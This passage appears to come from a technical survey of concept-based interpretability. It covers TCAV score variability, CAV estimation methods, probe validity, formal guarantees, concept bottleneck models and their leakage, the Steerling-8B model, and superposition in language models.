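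Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user may get a concept score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. A score of 0.7 suggests that the concept supports the class, while 0.5 suggests that it has no consistent effect. Kim and colleagues averaged over many runs for this reason, but they had no theory of how many runs or random images are enough.

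### How many random images are enough?

Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept images fixed, because labelled examples are scarce, and increased the number of random images, $N$. For CAVs from logistic regression, they proved that the variance of the vector (the sum of the variances of its entries) falls in proportion to $1/N$. They also varied $N$ from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs at each value for image classifiers, an income model on tabular data, language models and vision-language models. In every case, the vectors stabilised roughly as predicted.

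In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score soon stopped falling, even when more random images were used to train the CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau suspect the cause is images whose true derivative is at or near zero, since even a tiny error in the CAV then determines the sign of the estimated derivative.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, put numbers on this. They model one image's estimated derivative as a normal variable with mean $\mu$, the true derivative, and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ now counts all the examples behind the CAV. The probability that the image counts as positive is

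$$P(\text{positive}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. If $\mu$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, the probability is 0.69 with 25 examples, 0.84 with 100 and 0.98 with 400. If $\mu$ is zero, it is 0.5 for any number of examples, and the image's vote remains a coin toss.

Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using all the random images to compute one CAV when a stable vector is needed, for instance to correct a bias in the model. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the images into several sets, computing a score from each and averaging the results. With $s$ independent runs, the variance of the average falls in proportion to $1/s$. When they divided 2,000 random images into more and more subsets, the average score became steadier.

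### Smoother scores

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to divide the images. Each small set yields a noisier CAV, which pulls the average score towards 0.5 even when the concept has a real effect. Their method, α-TCAV, computes one CAV from all the examples and replaces each image's yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{vote} = \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S}{\tau}\right)$$

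Here $S$ is the derivative for the image, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of $S$ due to the CAV's variability, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the vote moves from 0 to 1. A derivative that is far from zero relative to its uncertainty still counts as nearly 0 or 1, but one close to zero counts as about a half. With $\kappa = 1$, the vote equals the probability that the true derivative is positive, if all values were equally likely beforehand. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the method reproduces the expected result of averaging $s$ runs, with no larger variance.

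The table applies their formulas to 400 examples, which the multi-run method divides into four sets of 100. One image has a true derivative of zero, and the other has a weak positive one ($\mu = \sigma/10$), so the correct vote for the second image is 1.

| Method | Variance, no effect | Average vote, weak effect | Variance, weak effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, yes-or-no vote | 0.250 | 0.98 | 0.022 |
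| Four CAVs, averaged votes | 0.063 | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| One CAV, smooth vote matched to four runs | 0.040 | 0.84 | 0.017 |
| One CAV, smooth vote with κ = 1 | 0.083 | 0.92 | 0.017 |

Averaging four runs makes the neutral image's vote much more stable, but it makes the other image's vote less decisive and more variable than with a single CAV.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten classes and 40, 160 or 400 examples, and redrew the examples 250 times in each setting. Standard TCAV varied most and the smooth version matched to several runs varied least, but the ranking of the concepts hardly changed. Smoothing therefore mainly helps users who report the score itself or compare it with a threshold, rather than those who only want to know which concepts matter most. Wenkmann and Garreau compared only yes-or-no votes, so their advice still holds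 for software that offers only those votes.

### Separating examples and finding the concept

A stable CAV may still point in the wrong direction, because the direction that best separates the concept images from the random ones may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

Suppose stripes raise the first of two units by 1, while the brightness of a photograph raises both units by the same varying amount. Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels out brightness and identifies striped images perfectly, so a classifier will find the direction (1, −1), even though stripes change the activations along (1, 0). For an image with the gradient (0.5, 1), the derivative is negative along the classifier's direction but positive along the true one, so TCAV would count the image against the concept when it should count in favour.

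Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, criticise CAVs that come from optimising separability. As a remedy, Pahde and colleagues propose pattern-based CAVs, which model the concept's own signal. In the simplest form, the software averages the activations of the concept images, averages those of the random images, and subtracts:

$$v_C \propto \bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{a}_{\text{random}}$$

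In the example, brightness averages out if both sets are equally bright, and the result is (1, 0). If the striped photographs are brighter on average, the difference also includes brightness, so the user still has to match the two sets.

This formula has become popular under several names. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean of all the images instead of the mean of the random ones, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) adopts the "SignalCAV", which is also the difference of the two means when each image either has the concept or lacks it. *ConEx* (2026), which turns concept vectors into saliency maps, uses the difference of means because it withstands perturbations better than a support vector machine.

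*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model. It uses the difference of means to explain the model, on the grounds that this direction has a closer causal connection to the model's outputs than a logistic-regression direction. However, it measures classification accuracy with a second direction that corrects for how the activations vary within each group.

Aslam and colleagues attribute the variance of TCAV scores to the choice of classifier. They report that the scores varied much less after they replaced the support vector machine with SignalCAV. Wenkmann and Garreau also tested the difference of means, which gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing. But score variance still levelled off in most of their settings, so a better classifier probably reduces the noise without removing the problem of derivatives near zero.

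### Accurate probes that miss the concept

Many researchers judge a CAV by how accurately its classifier, or probe, recognises the concept in new images. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested whether this is justified, using ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars. For each kind, it used 50 training images that contained the object and 50 that did not.

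For the concept "horse", the researchers first trained an ordinary probe. They then trained a second probe, using only images without horses, to separate 50 that the first probe had wrongly labelled "horse" from others. Averaged over the 148 concepts, probes trained this second way still classified 74% of new images correctly, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The similarity for "sink" and "toilet", two different objects that often appear in the same room, was 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept.

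The design contributes to both results, because a probe trained on horses selected the images for the second one. Even so, the second probe must detect something that occurs in pictures without horses, and this is enough for 74% accuracy. Accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a CAV represents its concept. This also weakens one argument for FastCAV, since Schmalwasser and colleagues use accuracy as one of their measures of quality.

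The same experiment shows that concepts can be hard to learn from so few images. Because the layer has far more dimensions than there were training images, the ordinary probes separated the training images perfectly for every concept, but they misclassified 19% of new images on average. If a layer represents a concept only weakly, or not along a single direction, the classifier may use accidental features of the training images instead.

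Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend checking what a CAV responds to, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that contribute to its response and comparing them with the object's outline. They also propose measuring whether the response persists when the image is altered. Probes did better on such tests when they didn't depend on the object's position or when their training took that position into account. The second option requires someone to outline the object in each training image, which is much more work than collecting pictures.

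### The choice of examples

Two people who test the same network for the same concept may collect different images. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), whose study Wenkmann and Garreau summarise, found that CAVs for one concept could have low cosine similarity when computed from different datasets. More images from the same source would not fix this, because each vector may be a precise estimate of a different direction.

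The bird experiment by Schnoor and colleagues illustrates how this happens. If the concept is "yellow breast" and most yellow-breasted birds belong to a few species, the difference between them and all other birds will partly reflect the shape and habitat of those species. To reduce this effect, the researchers also compared birds with and without an attribute within each species and averaged the differences. The share of images with a positive derivative could differ considerably between the two reference directions. With more examples, some of the smooth scores moved slightly further from the species-balanced result, because there was less noise to hide the systematic gap.

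Such a correction requires labels for both the concept and whatever might be confused with it. A user can more easily repeat the test with concept examples from another source and see whether the conclusion holds. TCAV's usual significance test doesn't do this, because it redraws only the random images.

People can also exploit this dependence. *Concept activation vectors* (2025), an earlier paper by Schnoor and others, calls the choice of images without the concept "rather arbitrary" and shows how an attacker could manipulate a CAV. On a small image classifier, the researchers pushed the derivatives for three classes towards signs they had chosen, which drives the TCAV score towards 0 or 1. Small changes to the concept images can also alter the explanation. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute one defence to Soni and colleagues (2020), who add small adversarial changes to the concept images while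 computing the CAV to make the vector less sensitive to them. A reader who receives only the final score cannot detect manipulation, and would need the images and the code to repeat the test.

### Disagreement between layers

Users must also choose a layer, and the same concept may pass the test in one layer and fail in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau report that Nicolson and colleagues (2025) found that CAVs are inconsistent across layers, overlap with those of related concepts, and can depend on where in the image the concept appears. We should expect some disagreement between layers, because a network may combine simple properties into more complex ones from one layer to the next. But a user who tries several layers and reports the most convincing result can find support for almost any borderline concept.

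Aslam and colleagues measured how closely each layer's concept scores agree with those of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. They defined agreement as 1 minus the average difference between the two layers' scores, and computed it for four architectures on five datasets, including faces, skin lesions and online comments. Agreement was mostly above 0.75 in the four layers before the penultimate one, and lower in earlier layers.

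The penultimate layer is an odd yardstick, however. The network usually computes a class logit from it with a single linear formula, $w_k \cdot a + b_k$, where $a$ is the vector of activations. The gradient is therefore $w_k$ for every image, and the derivative along the CAV is always $w_k \cdot v_C$. Aslam and colleagues point out that all the images must then vote the same way:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_k \cdot v_C > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

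A score of 1.0 in this layer doesn't show how the concept's influence varies among zebras. If $w_k \cdot v_C$ is close to zero, a slight turn of the CAV can change the score from 0 to 1. An agreement of 0.75 is also less impressive than it sounds, because an earlier layer that always scored 0.5 would have an agreement of 0.5 with a layer that can only score 0 or 1.

### Computing cost

Most of these remedies require users to repeat the analysis with new examples, layers or concepts, and the computing time adds up. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that the activations after the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 have 100,352 dimensions, and those in the last layer of a more recent vision model, EVA-02-L/14, have up to 1,049,600. Training a linear classifier on such vectors takes many passes over the data. FastCAV only has to average them, and it computed CAVs 46.4 times faster on average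 and up to 63.6 times faster in the best case.

Schmalwasser and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions, FastCAV finds the same direction as a support vector machine. The concept and random activations must each follow a normal distribution and vary equally in every direction, and nearly all the examples must influence the position of the classifier's boundary. The last condition is common when there are many more dimensions than images. The others rarely hold exactly, but in their experiments TCAV and ACE led to similar conclusions with vectors from either method. Because FastCAV needs less computation, they could also follow concepts through the training of a ResNet-50, which had previously taken too much computation.

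FastCAV does not speed up the second half of TCAV, which runs every test image through the network and computes a gradient for each. E-TCAV, by Aslam and colleagues, removes this step. In the penultimate layer, it replaces all the gradients with the single product $w_k \cdot v_C$, which is exact. For the few layers before that, it uses the penultimate layer's score as an approximation. E-TCAV is useful for a quick check or for testing concepts repeatedly during training, but it reduces every score to 0 or 1 and hides any real difference between the layers.

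### What a formal guarantee covers

Some researchers try to replace statistical scores with proofs. A completeness guarantee limits how much of the model's behaviour a set of concepts leaves out. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, study methods that rebuild a layer's activations from concepts, such as the matrix factorisations of Zhang and colleagues. Their main result is a chain of limits:

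$$\text{completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L_g \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

The fidelity error, which Zhang and colleagues had already measured, is the change in the outputs that this rebuilding causes. The completeness error is the smallest error that any function of the concepts could achieve in reproducing the outputs. $L_g$ is a limit on how much the rest of the network can amplify a change in the activations. With a reconstruction error of 0.1 and an $L_g$ of 50, the theorem guarantees only that the outputs differ by at most 5 on average, which may be too loose to be useful. The averages also refer to a particular set of inputs and don't cover unusual ones.

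A complete set of concepts isn't necessarily understandable. If every unit of the layer counted as a concept, the reconstruction would be perfect and the explanation complete, but nobody could understand it.

A sufficiency guarantee concerns one prediction. It identifies concepts that ensure the predicted class whatever happens to the others. OPTIMUS, which Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, introduced, finds such a set in the penultimate layer. Suppose three units, each with an activation between 0 and 1, determine how far "cat" leads "dog":

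$$\text{lead} = 4a_1 + a_2 - 2a_3$$

A photograph with the activations (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) gives "cat" a lead of 3.9. If only the first unit keeps its value, the worst case for "cat" is $a_2 = 0$ and $a_3 = 1$, and the lead is still 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. The first unit is therefore sufficient to guarantee "cat". It is also minimal, because the lead could fall to −2 with no unit fixed. With more classes, "cat" must keep its lead over every other class. OPTIMUS starts with all the units and removes them one at a time for as long as the guarantee holds.

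The proof needs a linear final layer, which most classifiers have, and activations with known limits, which many lack because ReLU has no upper limit. Hoarau and colleagues suggest using a different activation function or estimating the limits from samples, though estimated limits turn the proof into a statistical guarantee. The worst case may also be a combination of activations that no real image produces, so the set can be larger than necessary. A different order of removal may also leave a smaller set. Above all, a "concept" here is whatever activates a single unit, and it may have no name. OPTIMUS uses integrated gradients or a similar method to display the chosen units as a heat map, but the proof covers only the units, not the highlighted pixels.

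In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for sets of named concepts that are sufficient for a classifier's prediction. They take the concept directions from the text encoder of CLIP, a model that relates images to captions, and map them to the classifier's activations. They then erase concepts from an image's activations and check whether the prediction changes. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient. The method also finds minimal sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction.

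With 20 other concepts, a full check would cover over a million combinations of present and erased concepts. Canizales and colleagues reduce it to a single run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original prediction. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it. They also assume that each concept corresponds to a direction and can be erased without disturbing the others, though they acknowledge that real erasure procedures may disturb them. Anything the vocabulary doesn't describe can remain in the activations and contribute to the prediction. If the direction labelled "harbour" actually represents open water, the calculation will still certify "harbour" as sufficient.

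## Can a network be built to predict through named concepts?

TCAV and its successors search for concepts in networks that were trained without them. A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction from named concepts, so researchers don't have to estimate the concepts' role afterwards.

### The case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of relying on explanations of black boxes. A post-hoc explanation can never match its model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are.

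An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so the approximation could give weight to race even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

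Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error.

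Rudin also argues, more generally, that limited data usually allow many models with almost the same accuracy. Statisticians call these models a Rashomon set, and Rudin thinks a large set probably contains at least one model that people can understand. That is a good reason to look for such a model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), requiring interpretability reduces accuracy when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Whether any of them is depends on the task, and the evidence is mixed.

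Evidence from credit scoring supports Rudin. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts how Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac, tried many ways of making them more complex and saw no gain. His models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes mixed results from two other comparisons. In 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, though the difference was limited. A study of public policy found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

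By contrast, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) concludes that an accurate black box with post-hoc explanations gives up little of what a readable model that adds up one curve per variable would have shown. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, and the readable model had 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the black box ranked about 17 more pairs correctly per thousand.

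Whether such a gap matters depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Data over dialogue* (2025) reports London's argument that medicine should favour accuracy because patients' health depends on it, but disputes that argument. A citizen jury gave London's view some support, as participants were less likely to put interpretability first in healthcare than elsewhere.

Building a readable model also takes labour. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that such a model usually needs a lot of specialist knowledge to match a black box. Rudin accepts this and thinks high-stakes decisions justify the effort, but she admits that many organisations have no analysts who could build one.

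Most of this evidence comes from tabular data, where each column already has a meaning. A short list of rules about pixels would explain very little, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. For images, Rudin points to prototype networks, which compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the typical head of a blue jay, and add up the similarities. She reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. However, they explain their predictions with image patches, and a user still has to decide what the patches have in common.

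### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the units names from the start. Their co-authors included Been Kim, who had led the work on TCAV. A concept bottleneck model has two stages:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The first stage, $g$, turns an image $x$ into a short list of concept values, such as the severity of bone spurs in a knee X-ray. The second, $f$, computes the prediction $\hat{y}$ only from these values. A developer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for wrong concept values.

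Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages:

- Independent training teaches $g$ to predict the concepts from images and $f$ to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The stages meet only after training.
- Sequential training teaches $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the values that $g$ predicts, including its mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise a weighted sum of errors:

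$$L_Y\bigl(f(g(x)), y\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x), c_j\bigr)$$

Here $L_Y$ measures the error in the answer, $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the concept errors. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer is labeled with concept names but not trained to match them.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical signs that radiologists had rated. The second was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee column gives the typical error in grades (the root mean squared error), and the bird column gives the share of photographs that the model misclassified.

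| Training | Knee X-rays | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. On the birds, joint training added 2.4 percentage points of error, and the other two methods each added more than 6. Koh and colleagues call the results comparable, which is too favorable a description of the bird results.

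Linear probes used to find the same concepts in an ordinary network after training got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. If people already know which concepts matter, training the network on them works better than looking for them afterwards.

In another experiment, the researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, while the joint model's was 48.2%. An attribute such as "red wing" occurs in several species and therefore on several backgrounds, so $g$ is less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

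### Correcting a concept

Because the answer depends only on the concept values, a user can change one and see what follows. Suppose a knee model computes severity as

$$\hat{y} = 2a + b - 1$$

where $a$ stands for a bone spur and $b$ for a narrowed joint space. For one patient, the first stage predicts $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.9$, so the severity is 0.4 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.3. A doctor who can see an obvious spur changes $a$ to 1, and the output becomes 2 + 0.9 − 1 = 1.9. Nobody has to retrain anything.

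The doctor in the retinopathy study wanted to give one sign less weight, which TCAV didn't let her do. In a bottleneck with a linear second stage, she could find the weight and reduce it. An intervention changes only the model's calculation, though. Swelling may be a good predictor of arthritis without causing it, so the formula doesn't show what would happen if someone treated the swelling.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten signs reduced the knee error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Real doctors would probably achieve less, because the simulated expert never made a mistake. The bird results are even more optimistic, because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same attribute labels, so each correction also narrows down the species.

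Corrections worked best after independent training, because $f$ had learned from true concept labels, which the corrections also supplied. Corrections could fail after joint training. When $\lambda$ was only 0.01 on the knee task, replacing the predicted signs with the true ones slightly increased the error.

The knee formula shows how this can happen. Joint training might set $a = 0.5$ for an obvious spur and compensate with a larger weight, so that severity is $4a + b - 1$. With $b = 0.9$, the model still gives the right answer of 1.9. The unit is still named "bone spur", but its values no longer mean what a doctor would expect. If she enters 1 for "spur present", she gets 3.9, which is above the highest grade.

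### Who supplies the labels?

Someone has to label every concept in every training image, and the labels within one dataset may require different levels of expertise. In the chest X-rays that *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses, a layperson can spot a fracture or a support device, but identifying an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some of the 13 attributes need a radiologist. But Koh and colleagues argue that a doctor already looking at an image may be able to add labels cheaply, while finding more patients can be expensive or require invasive procedures.

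Vision-language models such as CLIP can score concepts without human labels. They convert images and sentences into vectors in a shared space, so software can measure how well "a bird with a red wing" fits a photograph. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, also used the language model GPT-3 to propose the descriptions. Their model predicts an image's class from CLIP's scores for these descriptions, which form the bottleneck.

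Across 11 datasets, their method was 11.7% more accurate than a linear probe without named concepts when there was one training image per class, and about as accurate with more data. Written descriptions evidently help when examples are scarce. But a linear probe on existing features is easier to beat than a network trained in full for the task.

A post-hoc bottleneck starts with a trained network, measures its activations along concept directions (CAVs, or directions from a vision-language model's text encoder) and trains a new final layer on the measurements. A label-free bottleneck learns a concept layer that reproduces the vision-language model's scores. Both remove most of the human labelling, which also served as a check on whether each concept was present. A vision-language model trained on web captions may score wing colours accurately but bone spurs poorly.

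### Leakage

Even with perfect labels, a concept value can carry information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two bird species both have red wings, so the value for "red wing" should be 1 for each. During joint training, $g$ can learn to output 0.7 for one species and 0.9 for the other, and $f$ can learn to tell them apart from these values. Both values count as correct at a threshold of 0.5, so concept accuracy looks perfect. If a user sets both to 1, the model can no longer distinguish the species.

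One way to measure this is to ask how much the predicted values $\hat{c}$ reveal about the answer $y$ to someone who already knows the true concepts $c$. Information theory expresses it as

$$I(\hat{c};\, y \mid c)$$

If the two species are equally common and wing colour is the only concept, the leakage is one bit, because the species can be determined exactly from the predicted value and not at all from the true label. Leakage above zero is not necessarily a fault. A predicted value of 0.7 may reflect real uncertainty about a blurred photograph, and if one species is harder to photograph, that uncertainty can help identify it. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) cites an information-theoretic measure of leakage and a method that inspects leakage with decision trees.

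*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) credits Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with discovering the problem. They found that joint training caused substantial leakage even when the concepts were decorrelated. Other studies tested whether the models predict each concept from the right part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same knee and bird datasets as Koh and colleagues and found that saliency maps for individual concepts also included irrelevant background. Raman and colleagues (2024) covered the part of an image that showed a concept, and the models still predicted values for that concept.

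A bird's body offers clues about a hidden beak, so some of those predictions may be reasonable. However, a model that recognises the species first and infers the beak from it has reversed the intended order. This is more likely because every bird of a species has the same concept labels.

The simplest remedy is to train the two stages independently. Encoding extra species information in the concept values then does not reduce the first stage's loss, and the second stage cannot learn to decode it because it trains on the true concept labels. On the bird dataset, independent training gave an error of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training. Some of the extra accuracy from joint training may therefore have come from leakage, though Koh and colleagues did not measure it.

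Another remedy is to add unlabelled concepts, or a side channel that goes straight from the image to the answer, on the assumption that concepts leak because the list is too short. These additions carry the missing information so that the named concepts don't have to. Koh and colleagues observe that a side channel spoils interventions. If a doctor corrects the model's prediction about a bone spur, the side channel may still respond to the spur in the image.

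A third approach, used in models such as GlanceNets, separates the image into independent factors and then matches these to concepts. Sinha and Zhang list ten bottleneck designs and credit four with addressing leakage, but none has all six properties they look for. They don't compare leakage on a common test, so their list doesn't show which remedy works best. They also describe attacks in which small changes to an image erase a concept or introduce a false one without changing the predicted class, so a normal-looking answer would come with a false explanation.

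Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, avoid learned concepts altogether, partly because people label them subjectively. Their PiNets compute a separate set of weights $\pi(x)$ for each image, multiply them by features $z$ that people can already interpret, and add up the results:

$$\hat{y} = \text{constant} + \sum_i \pi_i(x)\, z_i$$

In Lobet and Chiaromonte's experiments, the features are the pixels, so the weights form a heat map that directly determines the prediction. On artificial images with known correct answers, a version with a poorly chosen weight-producing stage classified accurately, but its maps located the relevant shapes barely better than chance. Lobet and Chiaromonte suggest that the network determined the class early and encoded it in arbitrary weights, much as a leaky bottleneck encodes the species in its "red wing" value. Better versions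 matched Grad-CAM, but they again explain predictions through pixels rather than named concepts.

### Bottlenecks in language models

A language model chooses the next piece of text from tens of thousands of options, and a few dozen concepts can't determine that choice. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds a layer of neurons that stand for concepts and uses automatic scoring where labels are missing. If a user raises the "sport" neuron, the model should write about sport. In the paper's own tests, these neurons identified the concepts in a prompt with accuracy less than 1% below that of Llama3-8B, an open language model trained for the same task. This result doesn't show whether the bottleneck makes the writing worse.

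Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, tried the idea at a much larger scale. *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with eight billion parameters, about 33,000 named concepts and another 100,000 that it learns on its own. Guide Labs distributes the model with a separate package because its architecture isn't in the widely used Hugging Face transformers library.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that the company trained a second model to label a trillion words and word fragments (tokens), because nobody could label that many by hand. In a check on 34 concepts, eight people rated how well names fitted lists of typical words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. In an earlier round with 100 concepts, though, annotators found a recognisable idea in such a list only 55% of the time.

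Just before it produces text, Steerling-8B divides its internal vector $h$ into a part from named concepts, $\hat{k}$, a part from discovered ones, $\hat{u}$, and a residual, $\varepsilon$. The score for each possible token $y$ is the sum of three contributions:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

where $W_y$ is the model's list of weights for that token. The company stresses that this sum is exact. But the residual is simply whatever remains, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, so the three parts would add up to $h$ even if the concepts were meaningless. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck forces all information through the named concepts, and this one doesn't.

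Guide Labs therefore penalises a large residual during training and reports that concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to each token. This figure includes the discovered concepts, which have no human label. It is also based on absolute values, so positive and negative contributions don't cancel. If named concepts contribute +5 to a score, discovered concepts −4 and the residual +1, concepts account for 90% by this measure, although concepts and the residual each add a net 1 to the final score of 2.

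The company says in its release post that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But according to the technical report, the developers kept the residual because designing the model without it reduced capability too much in a smaller trial.

In a post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a commenter on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the LessWrong forum, objected that training the model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the named concepts affecting its decisions. The formula addresses part of this objection, since changing $\hat{k}$ with the other parts fixed changes the output. But a concept called "shopping" could still carry information about other things, which is the leakage problem again.

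All the published figures on the loss in performance come from Guide Labs. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size range from 48.2 (LLaMA2 7B) to 67.3 (OLMo 2 7B), and Guide Labs estimates that they used 2 to 16 times as much computing as Steerling-8B. Most of the other models' scores come from their developers' own reports. The models also differ in training data and design, so the gap of almost 16 points between Steerling-8B and OLMo 2 doesn't measure the performance lost by predicting through concepts.

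A fairer test compares networks that differ only in whether they have the concept layer. Guide Labs did this with smaller networks and found that the layer shifted the curve of performance against computing by a small, fixed amount, so the penalty did not grow as computing increased. The largest of these runs used about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's computing, so the comparison is weak evidence about the full model. Steerling-8B's final prediction error was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 the company had extrapolated from the small networks.

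Predicting through named concepts is meant to give developers control over individual concepts, but this control required extra training. At first, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the developers pushed them. After they trained the model to respond, a language model graded its text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality, giving a combined score of 1.148. Before the extra training, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156, with a weaker presence of the concept but much better writing.

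## How are concepts found inside large language models?

TCAV and most concept bottleneck models start from a chosen list of concepts. A large language model handles nearly every subject people write about, so any such list leaves out most of what the model represents. Researchers who study language models have therefore largely switched to finding learned features first and naming them afterwards, as ACE did with image patches.

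A test can also be too narrow for the concept it is meant to detect. *The Story So Far*, an overview on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a direction computed from texts about cats. The model may represent cats as pets, cats in biology and cats in metaphors along different directions, and the test will find only those that the texts cover.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a vector of activations for each one, which every layer updates. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the units inside a language model's MLPs.

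### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron would be the most convenient unit of explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, describes an ideal neuron that is highly active at the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Researchers could change its activation to move the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, which means that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

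The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so its activations are points in a plane, and the network needs three features. There is no room for three perpendicular directions, but three unit vectors can be 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

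The vectors of all the active features add up to the activation vector $h$. A later layer reads feature $i$ by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i \cdot h)$.

| Active features | Activation vector | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, its reading is 1, and ReLU changes the other two readings from −0.5 to 0. When two are active, each reads only 0.5, because each vector lowers the other's reading by 0.5. When all three are active, the vectors cancel out and the later layer's readings are all 0.

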